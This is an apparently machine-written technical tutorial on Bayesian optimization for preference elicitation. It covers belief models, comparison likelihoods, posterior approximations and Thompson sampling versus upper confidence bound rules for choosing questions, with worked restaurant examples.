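# Bayesian Optimization for Preference Elicitation: Thompson Sampling and Upper Confidence Bound Rules for Choosing Questions

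## Choosing questions as an optimization problem

Preference elicitation is the task of finding out what a person likes by asking questions, usually so that a system can recommend something. Suppose a system has descriptions of 100 restaurants in Philadelphia and can ask a diner it has no record of only ten questions before recommending one. It has to choose questions that lead it to a restaurant the diner will like, ideally the one they would like best. Austin, Korikov and colleagues tested almost exactly this case in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024), using restaurants from the review site Yelp and yes-or-no questions, with a language model playing the diner. Researchers rely on such simulated users because conversations with real people are expensive to collect, as Gao, Lei and colleagues explain in *Advances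 and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021).

Each restaurant is an item, the general word for any option the system could recommend, such as a film or a recipe. The diner's utility for an item is a number that measures how much they value it, so they have a higher utility for a restaurant they prefer. The system never observes these utilities, and the diner could not list them either because they have never heard of most of the 100 restaurants. The system has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the utilities the diner might have. The belief about one restaurant may be concentrated near 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the belief about another may spread over the whole scale. The belief before an answer is the prior and the belief after it is the posterior, so the posterior from one question is the prior for the next.

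In a cold start, the system has no information about the user, such as the past orders, ratings or clicks that most recommender systems rely on. It can still have a lot of information about the restaurants. Austin and colleagues give their system a text description of every item, but start it with the same flat belief about each one, under which every utility between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

How far ten questions can narrow a list of 100 restaurants depends on what the system asks. Asking "would you like this restaurant?" ten times covers at most a tenth of the list. Asking about a feature that half the restaurants share could in principle halve the list, and seven perfect halvings are enough to reduce 100 restaurants to one, since 2 to the power of 7 is 128. Real conversations narrow the list much more slowly because features rarely split it evenly, descriptions leave things out, and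 people give answers they would not give again the next day.

### The loop

Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for finding the maximum of a function that can be evaluated only a limited number of times. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the typical target as a "black box", meaning that its formula and slope are unknown. One of its examples is a function evaluated by asking questions of a human subject, who will tolerate only so many. In the restaurant case, the function maps each restaurant to this diner's utility for it, and each question gives one noisy evaluation.

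The belief makes it workable to ask only a few questions. Without any assumptions, finding the best of 100 unrelated restaurants for certain takes 100 questions. Continuous spaces can require many more. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) cites a result that coming within ε of the maximum for certain takes (C/2ε)^d evaluations, where d is the number of dimensions and C limits how steeply the function can change. With five dimensions, C = 1 and ε = 0.05, that is 100,000 evaluations. Bayesian optimization gives up the guarantee. It starts from a prior, for instance that similar items have similar utilities, and tries to do well on average if the prior is roughly right.

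The method then runs as a loop:

1. The system sets up a prior belief about the diner's utility for every restaurant.
2. An acquisition rule, which is a rule for picking the next question from the current belief, scores the possible questions and selects the one with the highest score. Scoring costs only computer time, so the system can go through all 100 restaurants before it troubles the diner once.
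3. The system asks the question. It may ask for a rating of one item, for a choice between two, or for a yes or no about some feature.
4. The diner answers, not always reliably. To imitate a careless diner, Austin and colleagues replaced a quarter of the answers with random ones in some runs and half of them in others.
5. Bayes' rule combines the answer with the prior. Utilities that would have made the answer likely gain probability, the others lose it, and the result is the posterior.
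6. The system goes back to the second step with the posterior as its new prior. When the questions run out, it recommends the item with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility under the belief.

Frazier's general version of the procedure begins with a batch of evaluations, often at random points, and allows perhaps a few hundred in total. Ten questions to a diner leave little room for a random opening batch. The restaurant problem is also closer to a related problem Frazier mentions, Bayesian ranking and selection, in which the options form a finite list, the observations are noisy and the prior usually treats each option separately.

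The acquisition rule picks one question at a time as a compromise. A complete plan for ten yes-or-no questions would have to specify the next question after every possible sequence of answers, which takes 1,023 decisions, each with 100 restaurants to choose from. The best such plan exists in theory, but Frazier calls it extremely challenging to compute, and in 2018 judged that the errors and extra computation from approximating it often outweighed the gain.

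### The item asked about and the item recommended

It is easy to assume that the system should ask about whatever it would currently recommend. The two choices have different purposes, and they often come apart. Suppose that after nine questions only three restaurants are still of interest, and that the belief about them is this:

| Restaurant | Expected utility | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
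| B | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

If the conversation ended here, the system should recommend A. If it has one question left, it should ask about B. Asking about A would be almost useless, because the system already has a good idea of the answer. The diner may well value B at 0.78, which would change the recommendation. If not, the system still recommends A.

The final recommendation can even be an item that never came up in the questions. Frazier allows the loop to end by returning either the best point evaluated or the point with the highest posterior mean, evaluated or not. With so few questions, the second is the natural choice for recommendation. When a diner says yes to seafood, the expected utility of every seafood restaurant on the list rises, and the best of these may be one the system never mentioned. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in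 Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, define a method as two separate rules, an allocation strategy for choosing what to sample and a recommendation strategy for choosing what to return.

### Exploration and exploitation

Exploitation means asking about what already looks good, and exploration means asking about what the system is uncertain of. A system that does only one of these chooses questions poorly.

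A greedy rule, which always asks about the item with the highest expected utility, is pure exploitation. In the table, it would use the last question to ask about A. The damage can be larger over a whole conversation. Suppose the diner answers yes to an early question about pizza. Pizzerias move to the top of the list, the next questions are about thin crusts and wood ovens, and the system never learns that the diner likes Ethiopian food even more. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe the danger as missing superior options forever. Austin and colleagues print a dialogue in which GPT-3.5, a language model working without any explicit belief, receives a yes to its second question, extends that question slightly for its third, and then repeats the third as its fourth. They picked the dialogue by hand, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

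Pure exploration fails in the opposite way. A maximum-variance rule picks the item whose utility is most uncertain, which is C in the table. The answer would teach the system a lot about C but almost certainly wouldn't change the recommendation, since even a very favourable answer is unlikely to lift C above A. Brochu and colleagues' method avoids this in a one-dimensional toy problem. It leaves one region alone, even though the model is very uncertain there, because the model correctly predicts little improvement. Boutilier (2002) argues in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that a system can usually reach the best decision without knowing all of a person's preferences, and can ignore information that isn't worth the effort of getting. Gao and colleagues point out that failed exploration in a recommender uses up the user's limited time and energy, and that showing people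 unrelated items puts them off.

Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound each combine the aims in a single rule. Thompson sampling draws one possible set of utilities from the belief and asks about the item that is best in that draw. With the beliefs in the table, it would mostly ask about A, now and then about B, and almost never about C. The upper confidence bound rule asks about the item with the highest plausible utility, which is B. Both rules are standard for multi-armed bandits, problems in which a player repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines, sees what it pays, and must weigh trying less familiar machines against playing the one that has paid best.

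### Two kinds of regret

Bandit researchers measure a method's losses as regret, which they define in two ways. Cumulative regret is the sum, over all the questions, of the gap between the best item's utility and the utility of the item asked about. Simple regret is that gap for the final recommendation alone. If the diner's best restaurant has a utility of 0.9, and the system asks about restaurants with utilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 before recommending the last one, the cumulative regret is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.1 and the simple regret is 0.1.

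Bubeck and colleagues use two examples to show when each measure is appropriate. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient is ill, so each poor choice does harm and cumulative regret matters. A company testing formulas for a skin cream loses nothing by trying a bad one in the test phase, and cares only about the product it finally sells. Asking a diner ten questions is more like testing the skin cream, since a question about a bad restaurant uses up a question but doesn't make the diner eat there. Cumulative regret matters more when each question is itself a recommendation that the user acts on and then rates, as in some interactive recommender systems. A rule that keeps one kind of regret low is not necessarily the best rule for the other.

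### How experiments score a recommendation

Calculating regret requires the true utilities, which experimenters often do not have. They may know only which item or items a user likes. In that case, the system usually ranks its best guesses, commonly ten, and the experimenters score the list.

The reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first item the user likes, so a liked restaurant ranked fourth scores 0.25. Averaging over users gives the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. MRR@10 counts only the first ten places, so a user whose first liked restaurant comes eleventh or lower contributes zero. The hit ratio at ten is the share of users with an item they like anywhere in their top ten. Average precision suits users who like several items. For each liked item, it calculates the fraction of the list down to that point that the user likes, then averages these fractions. A user who likes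 two restaurants, ranked first and third, gets fractions of 1/1 and 2/3 and an average precision of 0.83. In the experiment of Austin and colleagues, every simulated diner likes exactly one restaurant, so average precision equals reciprocal rank.

These scores can look low, so it helps to compare them with random guessing. If a system orders 100 restaurants at random and the diner likes one of them, that restaurant has a 1 in 100 chance of landing in each position. The expected MRR@10 is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) / 100, or about 0.029, and the expected hit ratio at ten is 0.10. All the methods that Austin and colleagues tested began near these levels, as they should in a cold start.

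Very different results can also produce the same average. An MRR@10 of 0.25 could mean that every diner's restaurant came fourth, or that a quarter of the diners got the right restaurant in first place and the rest got lists without it.

### A short chronology

Preference elicitation began in decision analysis, for which *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) cites Keeney and Raiffa (1976). Bayesian optimization developed separately and started earlier. Frazier traces it to Kushner (1964), Močkus and Žilinskas in the 1970s, and Jones and colleagues (1998). Bayesian elicitation dates from *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000), followed by Boutilier (2002). *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) introduced active learning from comparisons. *Towards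 Conversational Recommender Systems* (Christakopoulou, Radlinski and Hofmann, 2016) used bandit rules to choose questions for new users of a restaurant recommender. In 2024, Handa and colleagues and Austin and colleagues brought language models into this work.

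## The belief about the user and how an answer changes it

The loop stores its belief about the user's utilities as a probability distribution and updates it with Bayes' rule after each answer. The update requires a likelihood, which gives the probability of each answer for particular values of the utilities. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so the designer has to assume both which utilities are plausible at the start and how people turn utilities into answers. Belief models differ mostly in how much an answer about one item changes the belief about the others.

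### A separate count for each item

The simplest model treats the user's utility for an item as the probability that they would say yes to it. Each item has its own Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a / (a + b), and it generally gets narrower as a + b grows. Austin and colleagues start every restaurant at Beta(1, 1), which is a flat prior.

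Each answer updates the belief by adding one to a for a yes or one to b for a no. This follows from Bayes' rule because the Beta density is proportional to u^(a−1) × (1−u)^(b−1), and a yes multiplies it by u. Starting from Beta(1, 1), a first yes gives Beta(2, 1) and raises the restaurant's expected utility from 0.50 to 0.67. Three yeses and a no give Beta(4, 2), which has the same mean but a smaller standard deviation, 0.18 instead of 0.24.

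An answer about one restaurant doesn't change the belief about the other 99. The prior is a product of 100 separate distributions, and the likelihood of the answer depends on the utility of only one restaurant, so Bayes' rule leaves the other 99 factors unchanged. After a yes to one pizzeria, the estimate for an identical pizzeria next door stays at 0.50. Austin and colleagues avoid this by having a language model judge how much each answer bears on every restaurant's description.

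The count update also assumes that repeated answers are independent. A diner who says yes to the same restaurant three times in a minute has given one piece of information, but the update counts it as three.

### A vector of tastes

An answer carries over to other items if the belief is about the user's tastes. In the linear Gaussian model, each item has a known vector x of features, such as how spicy and how expensive the food is. The user has an unknown vector w with one weight per feature. The utility is the product of the two vectors, u(x) = w·x, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The prior over w is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The model assumes that the user's rating r is the utility plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². One rating changes the belief as follows:

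- new mean = μ + Σx (r − x·μ) / (xᵀΣx + σ²)
- new covariance = Σ − Σx xᵀΣ / (xᵀΣx + σ²)

The term r − x·μ is the difference between the actual rating and the predicted one. The denominator is the total variance of the rating, which comes partly from uncertainty about the user and partly from noise, so a noisier rating changes the belief less.

Suppose there are two features and the prior has mean (0, 0) and the identity matrix as covariance, so each weight has variance 1. The user rates the item (1, 0) at 1, and the noise variance is 1. The denominator is 1 + 1 = 2. The mean becomes (0.5, 0), and the variances of the two weights become 0.5 and 1. For an item the user has not rated, (0.8, 0.6), the expected utility rises from 0 to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the variance falls from 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 to 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 1 = 0.68. The belief about an item at (0, 1) does not change, because that item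 shares no feature with the rated one.

A rating of −1 would have moved the mean to (−0.5, 0) but produced the same variances. In this model, the loss of uncertainty depends on which item the system asks about, not on the answer, so the system can calculate it before asking.

The model gives up some realism. It assumes that each extra unit of spice adds the same amount of utility, so it can't represent a diner who likes medium spice best unless someone adds a feature for that. It also assumes that people rate on a consistent numerical scale.

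### Utilities of any shape

The example relates the two items only through the product of their vectors, which is 0.8. The new expected utility is 0.8 × 1 / 2 = 0.4 and the new variance is 1 − 0.8² / 2 = 0.68. A Gaussian process replaces this product with a kernel, which can be any suitable measure of similarity between two items. The Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the utilities of any set of items have a joint Gaussian distribution, and the kernel gives the covariance of each pair. With the plain product as its kernel, it reproduces the linear model.

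*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) uses the example of a woman's favourite temperature at home. Her utility has three separate peaks, for exercising, working and relaxing, which no straight line can fit. The kernel is the squared exponential, exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²), with a lengthscale ℓ of 1.5 degrees. It gives temperatures one degree apart a similarity of 0.80, and temperatures three degrees apart a similarity of 0.14. An answer about 20 degrees therefore changes the belief about 21 a lot, about 23 a little, and about 25 hardly at all. The remaining assumption is that similar items have similar utilities, where the features and the lengthscale define "similar".

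The usual drawback of a Gaussian process is computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of answers. This hardly matters in a conversation of ten questions, but it limits longer runs. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) ran a Gaussian process method for ten hours on a two-dimensional test function, and it completed an average of 850 comparisons. Their own method keeps a Gaussian belief over only the last layer of a neural network, about 512 parameters in the language-model version. This is in effect the vector-of-tastes model with features learned by the network.

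### Answers that compare two items

Many people find it hard to say why a slice of cake deserves a 7 and not an 8, but easy to say that they prefer chocolate cake to carrot cake. For that reason, many Gaussian process systems ask comparison questions. The standard likelihood assumes that the user perceives each item's utility with some error, and names the item that seems better at that moment. If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ on each item, the result is the probit form:

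P(user prefers A to B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 σ))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If A and B have equal utility, the user is equally likely to pick either. If A is better by σ, the user picks A about 76% of the time, and if it is better by 3σ, about 98%. Some papers put a single error on the whole comparison, which removes the √2. A gap of σ then gives 84%, so noise values from different papers are not interchangeable.

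The logistic form is 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / s)), where s sets the amount of noise. It follows from errors with a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side. If the errors have the same standard deviation σ as in the probit form, the two forms give similar results for close items. At a gap of σ, the user picks the better item 78% of the time under the logistic form. The forms differ more for lopsided pairs. At a gap of 4σ, the user picks the worse item about once in 430 comparisons under the probit form and about once in 170 under the logistic, so one careless answer distorts the belief less under the logistic form. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) extends the logistic form to people who choose one or several images from a larger set.

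Both forms treat the errors in different answers as independent, which can be wrong. If the diner confuses restaurant A with a worse place of a similar name, every comparison involving A will be off in the same direction. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated this kind of persistent error with 80 comparisons of home temperatures. The model that ignored the shared error fitted the noise as if it were real preference, and its uncertainty was too small. They address this by giving each item one error that stays the same across all its comparisons.

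Comparisons are also limited because their formulas contain only differences in utility, so adding the same amount to every utility changes nothing. A system that asks only comparison questions can find the diner's favourite on the list but cannot tell whether the diner would enjoy it.

### Approximating the posterior

With ratings, a Gaussian prior gives a Gaussian posterior, and the two update formulas are exact. With comparisons, each answer multiplies the prior by a Φ curve, and the product is no longer Gaussian. To normalise it, the system must find the probability that a Gaussian variable with one dimension per answer falls in a certain region, which has no general formula. Systems usually replace the true posterior with a similar Gaussian.

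The Laplace approximation finds the most probable set of utilities and centres a Gaussian there, with a width that matches the curvature of the posterior at its peak. Expectation propagation adjusts a Gaussian one answer at a time so that its mean and variance match those of the true posterior as well as possible. How much this matters is clear from a single comparison. Give A and B independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1, let the error on each item have a standard deviation of 0.1, and suppose the user picks A. The beliefs about the gap u(A) − u(B) are then:

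| Belief about the gap | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability that B is really better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.12 | 0.86 | 3% |
| Expectation propagation | 1.12 | 0.86 | 10% |
| Laplace | 0.34 | 0.55 | 27% |

The exact posterior is lopsided. The answer removes nearly all the probability below zero, which leaves a peak just above zero and a long tail to the right. The Laplace approximation centers its Gaussian at the peak, far below the mean, and so gives a large probability that this very reliable user chose the worse item. Expectation propagation matches the mean and variance, but its Gaussian is symmetric and still puts too much probability below zero.

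Laplace does much better when the answers are noisy. If the error on each item has a standard deviation of 1, the exact mean gap is 0.80 and Laplace gives 0.72. This may explain why the literature disagrees about Laplace. Bonilla, Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, chose it for its speed and cited earlier work that found it a good approximation for preference data. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) found Laplace much worse than the exact posterior on the same data.

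The exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, which is a Gaussian process with extra parameters for asymmetry. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) proves that a skew Gaussian process prior with probit answers gives a skew Gaussian process posterior. The same framework covers ratings, yes-or-no answers and comparisons in one belief, which suits a conversation that mixes them. The formula still contains the intractable probability, so in practice the system draws samples from the posterior, and Thompson sampling needs only one sample per question. Benavoli and Azzimonti use a sampler that never discards a draw, and they cite *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2023) for a detailed comparison in which sampling was more accurate than the Gaussian approximations.

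Despite this, Gaussian approximations are still common. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses the Laplace approximation with the probit form. So does *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which helps a user choose the best language model from a finite list, much like choosing from a list of restaurants. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) instead uses variational inference, which searches for the Gaussian that best fits the posterior overall. The method summarises the utility function by its values at a limited number of points, so it can handle large sets of answers.

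A decision tree can also replace the Gaussian process. *DT-PBO* (2025) splits the items by their features, choosing at each step the split that best separates the winners of past comparisons from the losers. All the items in a final group share one utility, and the Laplace approximation gives a Gaussian belief about it. The user can read the tree and see, for instance, that oiliness drives their choice of sushi. In tests on eight artificial utility functions, with 20 opening comparisons and 200 more, the tree did better than two Gaussian process methods on three functions, about as well on three, and worse on two smooth ones. It ran 10 to 400 times faster.

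*DT-PBO* also includes a test on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The tree and a Gaussian process each found the user's favourite in fewer than nine comparisons about 70% of the time. For comparison, a simple knockout among ten items takes nine comparisons and always finds the favourite if the answers are consistent. One weakness of the tree is that the system treats the chosen splits as certain, though a few different answers might have produced others. Another is that comparing two items in the same group gives no information about their utilities.

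### Starting from earlier users

If the system has already questioned thousands of other users, a flat prior wastes what it learned from them. Bonilla and colleagues extend the Gaussian process to cover users as well as items. The covariance between one user's utility for one item and another user's utility for another item is the similarity of the users multiplied by the similarity of the items. An earlier user's preference for fatty tuna over cucumber roll therefore shifts the prior for a new user, and shifts it more if the two users are similar.

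The system learns which features matter for similarity from earlier users, by adjusting the kernel to make their answers as probable as possible. It keeps those settings fixed during the conversation because relearning them after every answer would be too slow.

They tested this on the sushi rankings of 5,000 Japanese users, describing each user by 85 numbers for age, gender, region and similar facts, and each sushi by 15. They trained the model on only 50 users at a time, with about five comparisons for each kind of sushi. Over up to 16 questions, their recommendations lost less utility than those of two rival methods. Those methods used no data from other users but also chose their questions differently, so this result doesn't isolate the value of the prior. A second test isolates it better, because it compared the same system with and without kernel settings learned from earlier users.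 The system did significantly worse with the default settings.

This prior requires personal details that a new user may not want to give. It works best where those details predict taste, as region does for food in Japan. In their restaurant study, Christakopoulou and colleagues also got better results by starting with other users' data.

### "Neither", and differences too small to notice

All the comparison likelihoods so far assume that the user picks one of the two items, but people often decline to choose. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Among pairs of models with nearly equal records, the median share of ties was 21.1%, and ties became rarer as the gap between the models grew. A tie is therefore evidence that two items are close, and a system that discards ties loses that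 evidence.

The classic model of this behaviour is the just noticeable difference, which Benavoli and Azzimonti take from Luce (1956). A person prefers A to B only if u(A) exceeds u(B) by more than a threshold, and otherwise notices no difference. With a threshold of 0.025 and utilities of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, the person can't separate the first item from the second or the second from the third, but prefers the third to the first. A system that treated "no difference" as "exactly equal" would conclude that all three were equal, which contradicts the preference for the third over the first.

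Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, combine the threshold with noise. Write Δ for the true gap u(A) − u(B) and γ for the threshold. The three possible answers have these probabilities:

- the user prefers A: Φ((Δ − γ) / (√2 σ))
- the user prefers B: Φ((−Δ − γ) / (√2 σ))
- the user notices no difference: whatever remains

If γ is half of σ, a user comparing two items of equal utility answers "no difference" 28% of the time. That falls to 22% when the utilities differ by σ and to 3% when they differ by 3σ. A single "no difference" answer is therefore good evidence against a large gap but barely helps distinguish a small gap from none. The system learns both γ and the utilities from the user's answers.

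The model was tested on seven artificial utility functions, with simulated users who answered "no difference" in roughly 10% to 35% of random comparisons. On all seven, after 30 rounds, the version that learned the threshold recommended an item closer to the best possible utility, on average, than the version with the threshold fixed at zero. On the Branin function, this gap from the best utility, called inference regret, was 0.020 for the learned threshold and 0.031 for the fixed one. The learned version's belief also put 90% of random pairs in the right order, against 82% for the fixed version. When every answer was definite, an existing method that assumes definite answers had the lowest regret. The threshold began to help when around one answer in ten was "no difference".

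The belief model alone did not produce the whole gain. Erarslan and colleagues also combined the same three-outcome belief with two upper confidence bound rules, which ignore the threshold when choosing the next item. On Branin, those rules had regrets of 0.047 and 0.039, worse than the 0.034 of the method that assumes definite answers. Their own rule accounts for how likely a "no difference" answer is, so it avoids asking about pairs the user probably can't tell apart.

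In a trial, three human operators used the system to tune a machine that makes plant-based meat, comparing each sample with the one before. Each operator noticed no difference in 2 to 4 of the 30 rounds. All three were satisfied with the final recipe, and none preferred the alternatives they then tried by hand. The trial had no comparison group.

Even a system that models ties correctly learns less from them than from definite answers. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) simulated people ranking sets of alternatives and raised the utility gap below which they declared a tie. At the largest gap, about 37% of sessions contained a tie, and one score for the Bayesian method's rankings fell by about a fifth, from 0.354 to 0.285, though the paper treats this as a sign of robustness.

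A harder problem is that "neither" has several meanings. A diner may find two restaurants equally good, prefer one for its food and the other for its price, or dislike both. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forced choices erase these differences, because a clear preference and a reluctant pick between conflicting values are recorded the same way. Benavoli and Azzimonti can represent the conflict by giving one person several utility functions, so that neither restaurant is preferred if each scores higher on a different function. A likelihood that depends only on differences in utility cannot represent dislike of both, so the system has to ask about a single item to learn it.

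## Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds for questions about single items

Two systems with the same belief about a diner will ask different questions if they use different acquisition rules. The simplest question names one item and asks for a rating or a yes or no. Three restaurants with separate Beta beliefs are enough to show how the rules differ:

- A has the belief Beta(9, 3), which a flat prior becomes after eight yeses and two noes. Its expected utility is 0.75.
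- B has the belief Beta(2, 1), from a single yes. Its expected utility is 0.67.
- C has the belief Beta(2, 6), from one yes and five noes. Its expected utility is 0.25.

### Thompson sampling

William R. Thompson proposed the first of the two rules in 1933, for choosing between two treatments when the evidence favours one but isn't conclusive. He suggested using each treatment in proportion to the probability that it is the better one, whereas the usual practice was to treat both alike up to some point and then drop one. Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, justifies the rule by showing that it equalises two risks. If P is the probability that the first treatment is better, the risk of wrongly using the first and the risk of wrongly using the second are both P × (1 − P).

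Calculating these probabilities for a long list of items would be tedious, but the system doesn't have to. It can get the same proportions by sampling:

1. The system draws one utility at random from its belief about each item. For the three restaurants it might draw 0.71 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.30 for C.
2. It asks about the item with the highest draw, here B.
3. It updates the belief with the answer and makes fresh draws for the next question.

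In Thompson sampling, the probability that an item has the highest draw, and is therefore asked about next, equals its probability of being the favourite under the belief.

For A and B this probability has a short derivation. The density of Beta(2, 1) is 2u, so the probability that B's utility is below some value a is a², and the probability that it is above is 1 − a². Averaging over the possible values of A gives

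P(B beats A) = 1 − E[A²] = 1 − (9/12 × 10/13) = 0.423.

C has only a 0.3% probability of being the best of the three items. Thompson sampling therefore selects a question about A roughly 57% of the time, B 42% of the time, and C almost never.

Thompson did the sampling with ball bearings in a triangular box made from a cardboard lid. For these two restaurants, the box would hold 11 bright balls for A (ten answers plus one) and 2 dull ones for B (one answer plus one). He would shake the box, let the balls line up along the long side and read them from the left. A wins if three bright balls, one more than its number of noes, come before the first dull one. The chance of that is 11/13 × 10/12 × 9/11 = 0.577, so B's chance of winning is 0.423.

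In one of Thompson's tests, one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time. Over four runs of 40 trials, the box chose the useless treatment 5, 9, 7 and 5 times. When the failure rates were 75% and 50%, it chose the worse treatment 23 and 14 times in two runs of 100 trials.

On any single question, Thompson sampling asks about the worse of A and B with probability 2 × 0.577 × 0.423, or 49%, compared with 42% for always asking about A. In return, the system collects answers that may change which item it rates higher.

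### Upper confidence bounds

The second rule, the upper confidence bound, scores each item without random draws. The score is a plausible best case for how much the user likes the item, and the system asks about the item with the highest score. An item can score high because the user is predicted to like it or because there is little information about it.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer gave the bandit version its standard form, UCB1, in 2002. An item's score is its average result so far plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays of that item. UCB1 has no prior, so it has to try every item once before it can score them all. With 100 restaurants and ten questions, it would never finish this first round.

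The Bayesian versions take the best case from the belief, so they can score an item that the system has never asked about. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, define the score for a Gaussian process belief as

score(x) = μ(x) + √β × σ(x),

where μ(x) is the expected utility of item x, σ(x) is its standard deviation, and β sets how much the uncertainty counts. They read the score as an upper percentile of the belief about that item. Under a Gaussian belief the two descriptions are interchangeable, since one standard deviation above the mean is the 84th percentile and 1.64 standard deviations is the 95th.

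For Beta beliefs, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation and a percentile give different upper bounds. B has a standard deviation of 0.24, so its mean plus two standard deviations is 1.14, though no utility can exceed 1. A percentile is always within the range of possible utilities. The 95th percentile is √0.95, or 0.97, for B, 0.92 for A and 0.52 for C.

### The same three restaurants under every rule

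The table compares the two rules with the simpler ones. It shows the probability of asking about each restaurant for Thompson sampling and random choice, and each restaurant's score for the other rules.

| Rule | A | B | C | Next question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (expected utility) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.25 | A |
| Maximum variance (standard deviation) | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.14 | B |
| UCB, mean plus one standard deviation | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.39 | B |
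| UCB, 95th percentile | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.52 | B |
| UCB, median | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.23 | A |
| Thompson sampling | 57% | 42% | 0.3% | A or B |
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% | any |

UCB's choice depends on its parameter. Below about the 66th percentile the rule picks A, like the greedy rule, and above it the rule picks B. In the other form of UCB, the switch comes at 0.72 standard deviations. Reporting that an experiment used "UCB" without giving the parameter's value therefore doesn't fully specify the rule. Thompson sampling has no such parameter, but the width of the prior has a similar effect. If the prior is too narrow, the draws cluster too closely and the system explores too little.

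Suppose the system uses the 95th percentile and asks about B, and the user says no. The belief about B becomes Beta(2, 2), its 95th percentile drops from 0.97 to 0.86, and the system asks about A next. Under Thompson sampling, a no would cut B's chance of beating A from 42% to 18%, and a yes would raise it to 55%. The greedy rule reacts much more slowly. A yes to A raises A's expected utility to 0.77 and a no lowers it to 0.69. Both are above B's 0.67, so the greedy system asks about A again either way. It moves to B only after two noes in a row, even though B started with a 42% chance of being the better restaurant.

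The maximum-variance rule is a good way to learn the whole utility function. Srinivas and colleagues show that it achieves at least 63% of the largest possible information gain. But with Gaussian noise its choices don't depend on the user's answers, so it asks as much about items the user clearly dislikes as about items that might be the favorite.

Thompson sampling and UCB don't help much unless an answer about one item also changes the belief about others. Suppose there are 100 restaurants, each with its own flat prior, and the diner says yes to the first one. The belief about that restaurant becomes Beta(2, 1), and the chance that its draw beats the other 99 is 2/101, or about 2%. Thompson sampling will therefore almost certainly ask about a new restaurant next, and will keep doing so for most of the first ten questions. With UCB at the 95th percentile, the first restaurant scores 0.97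 and every other one 0.95, so the system keeps asking about the first restaurant for as long as the diner says yes.

### Drawing one user or drawing each item

When the belief is about a vector of tastes, Thompson sampling draws one whole vector w that the answers so far have not ruled out, and calculates every item's utility from it. In the two-feature example from the previous section, a user rated the item (1, 0) at 1, which left a mean of (0.5, 0) and variances of 0.5 and 1. One draw might be w = (0.2, 0.9). The items (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) then have utilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.90, so the system asks about the third. Another draw might be (1.1, −0.3), which gives utilities of 1.10, 0.70 and −0.30, so the system asks about the first.

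UCB can be applied to the same example without random draws. The items (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) have expected utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.71, 0.82 and 1. The greedy rule picks (1, 0), which the user has already rated, and the maximum-variance rule picks (0, 1), which has no features in common with the rated item. UCB adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected utility, and for any multiple between 0.85 and 2.28 it picks (0.8, 0.6), which partly overlaps with the rated item.

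Drawing each item's utility separately from that item's own distribution is equivalent to standard Thompson sampling when the items have separate Beta beliefs, because the items are independent, but it changes the choice of questions a lot when they share a taste vector. Suppose the list has 20 nearly identical pizzerias, each with an expected utility of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and one Ethiopian restaurant with an expected utility of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the system draws a whole user, the pizzerias' utilities rise or fall together, and they beat the Ethiopian restaurant in 31% of draws. If it makes 21 separate draws, at least one pizzeria almost always gets a high utility by chance, so the system asks about a pizzeria more than 99% of the time.

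The extra exploration is mostly wasted, because one answer about a pizzeria also reveals most of what the system could learn about the other 19. The inflation comes from taking the highest of many draws that should have been correlated. UCB avoids the inflation because a duplicate gets the same score as the original. With the multiple set to one, each pizzeria scores 0.70 and the Ethiopian restaurant 0.65, so the system asks about one pizzeria, and the answer changes the scores of all 20.

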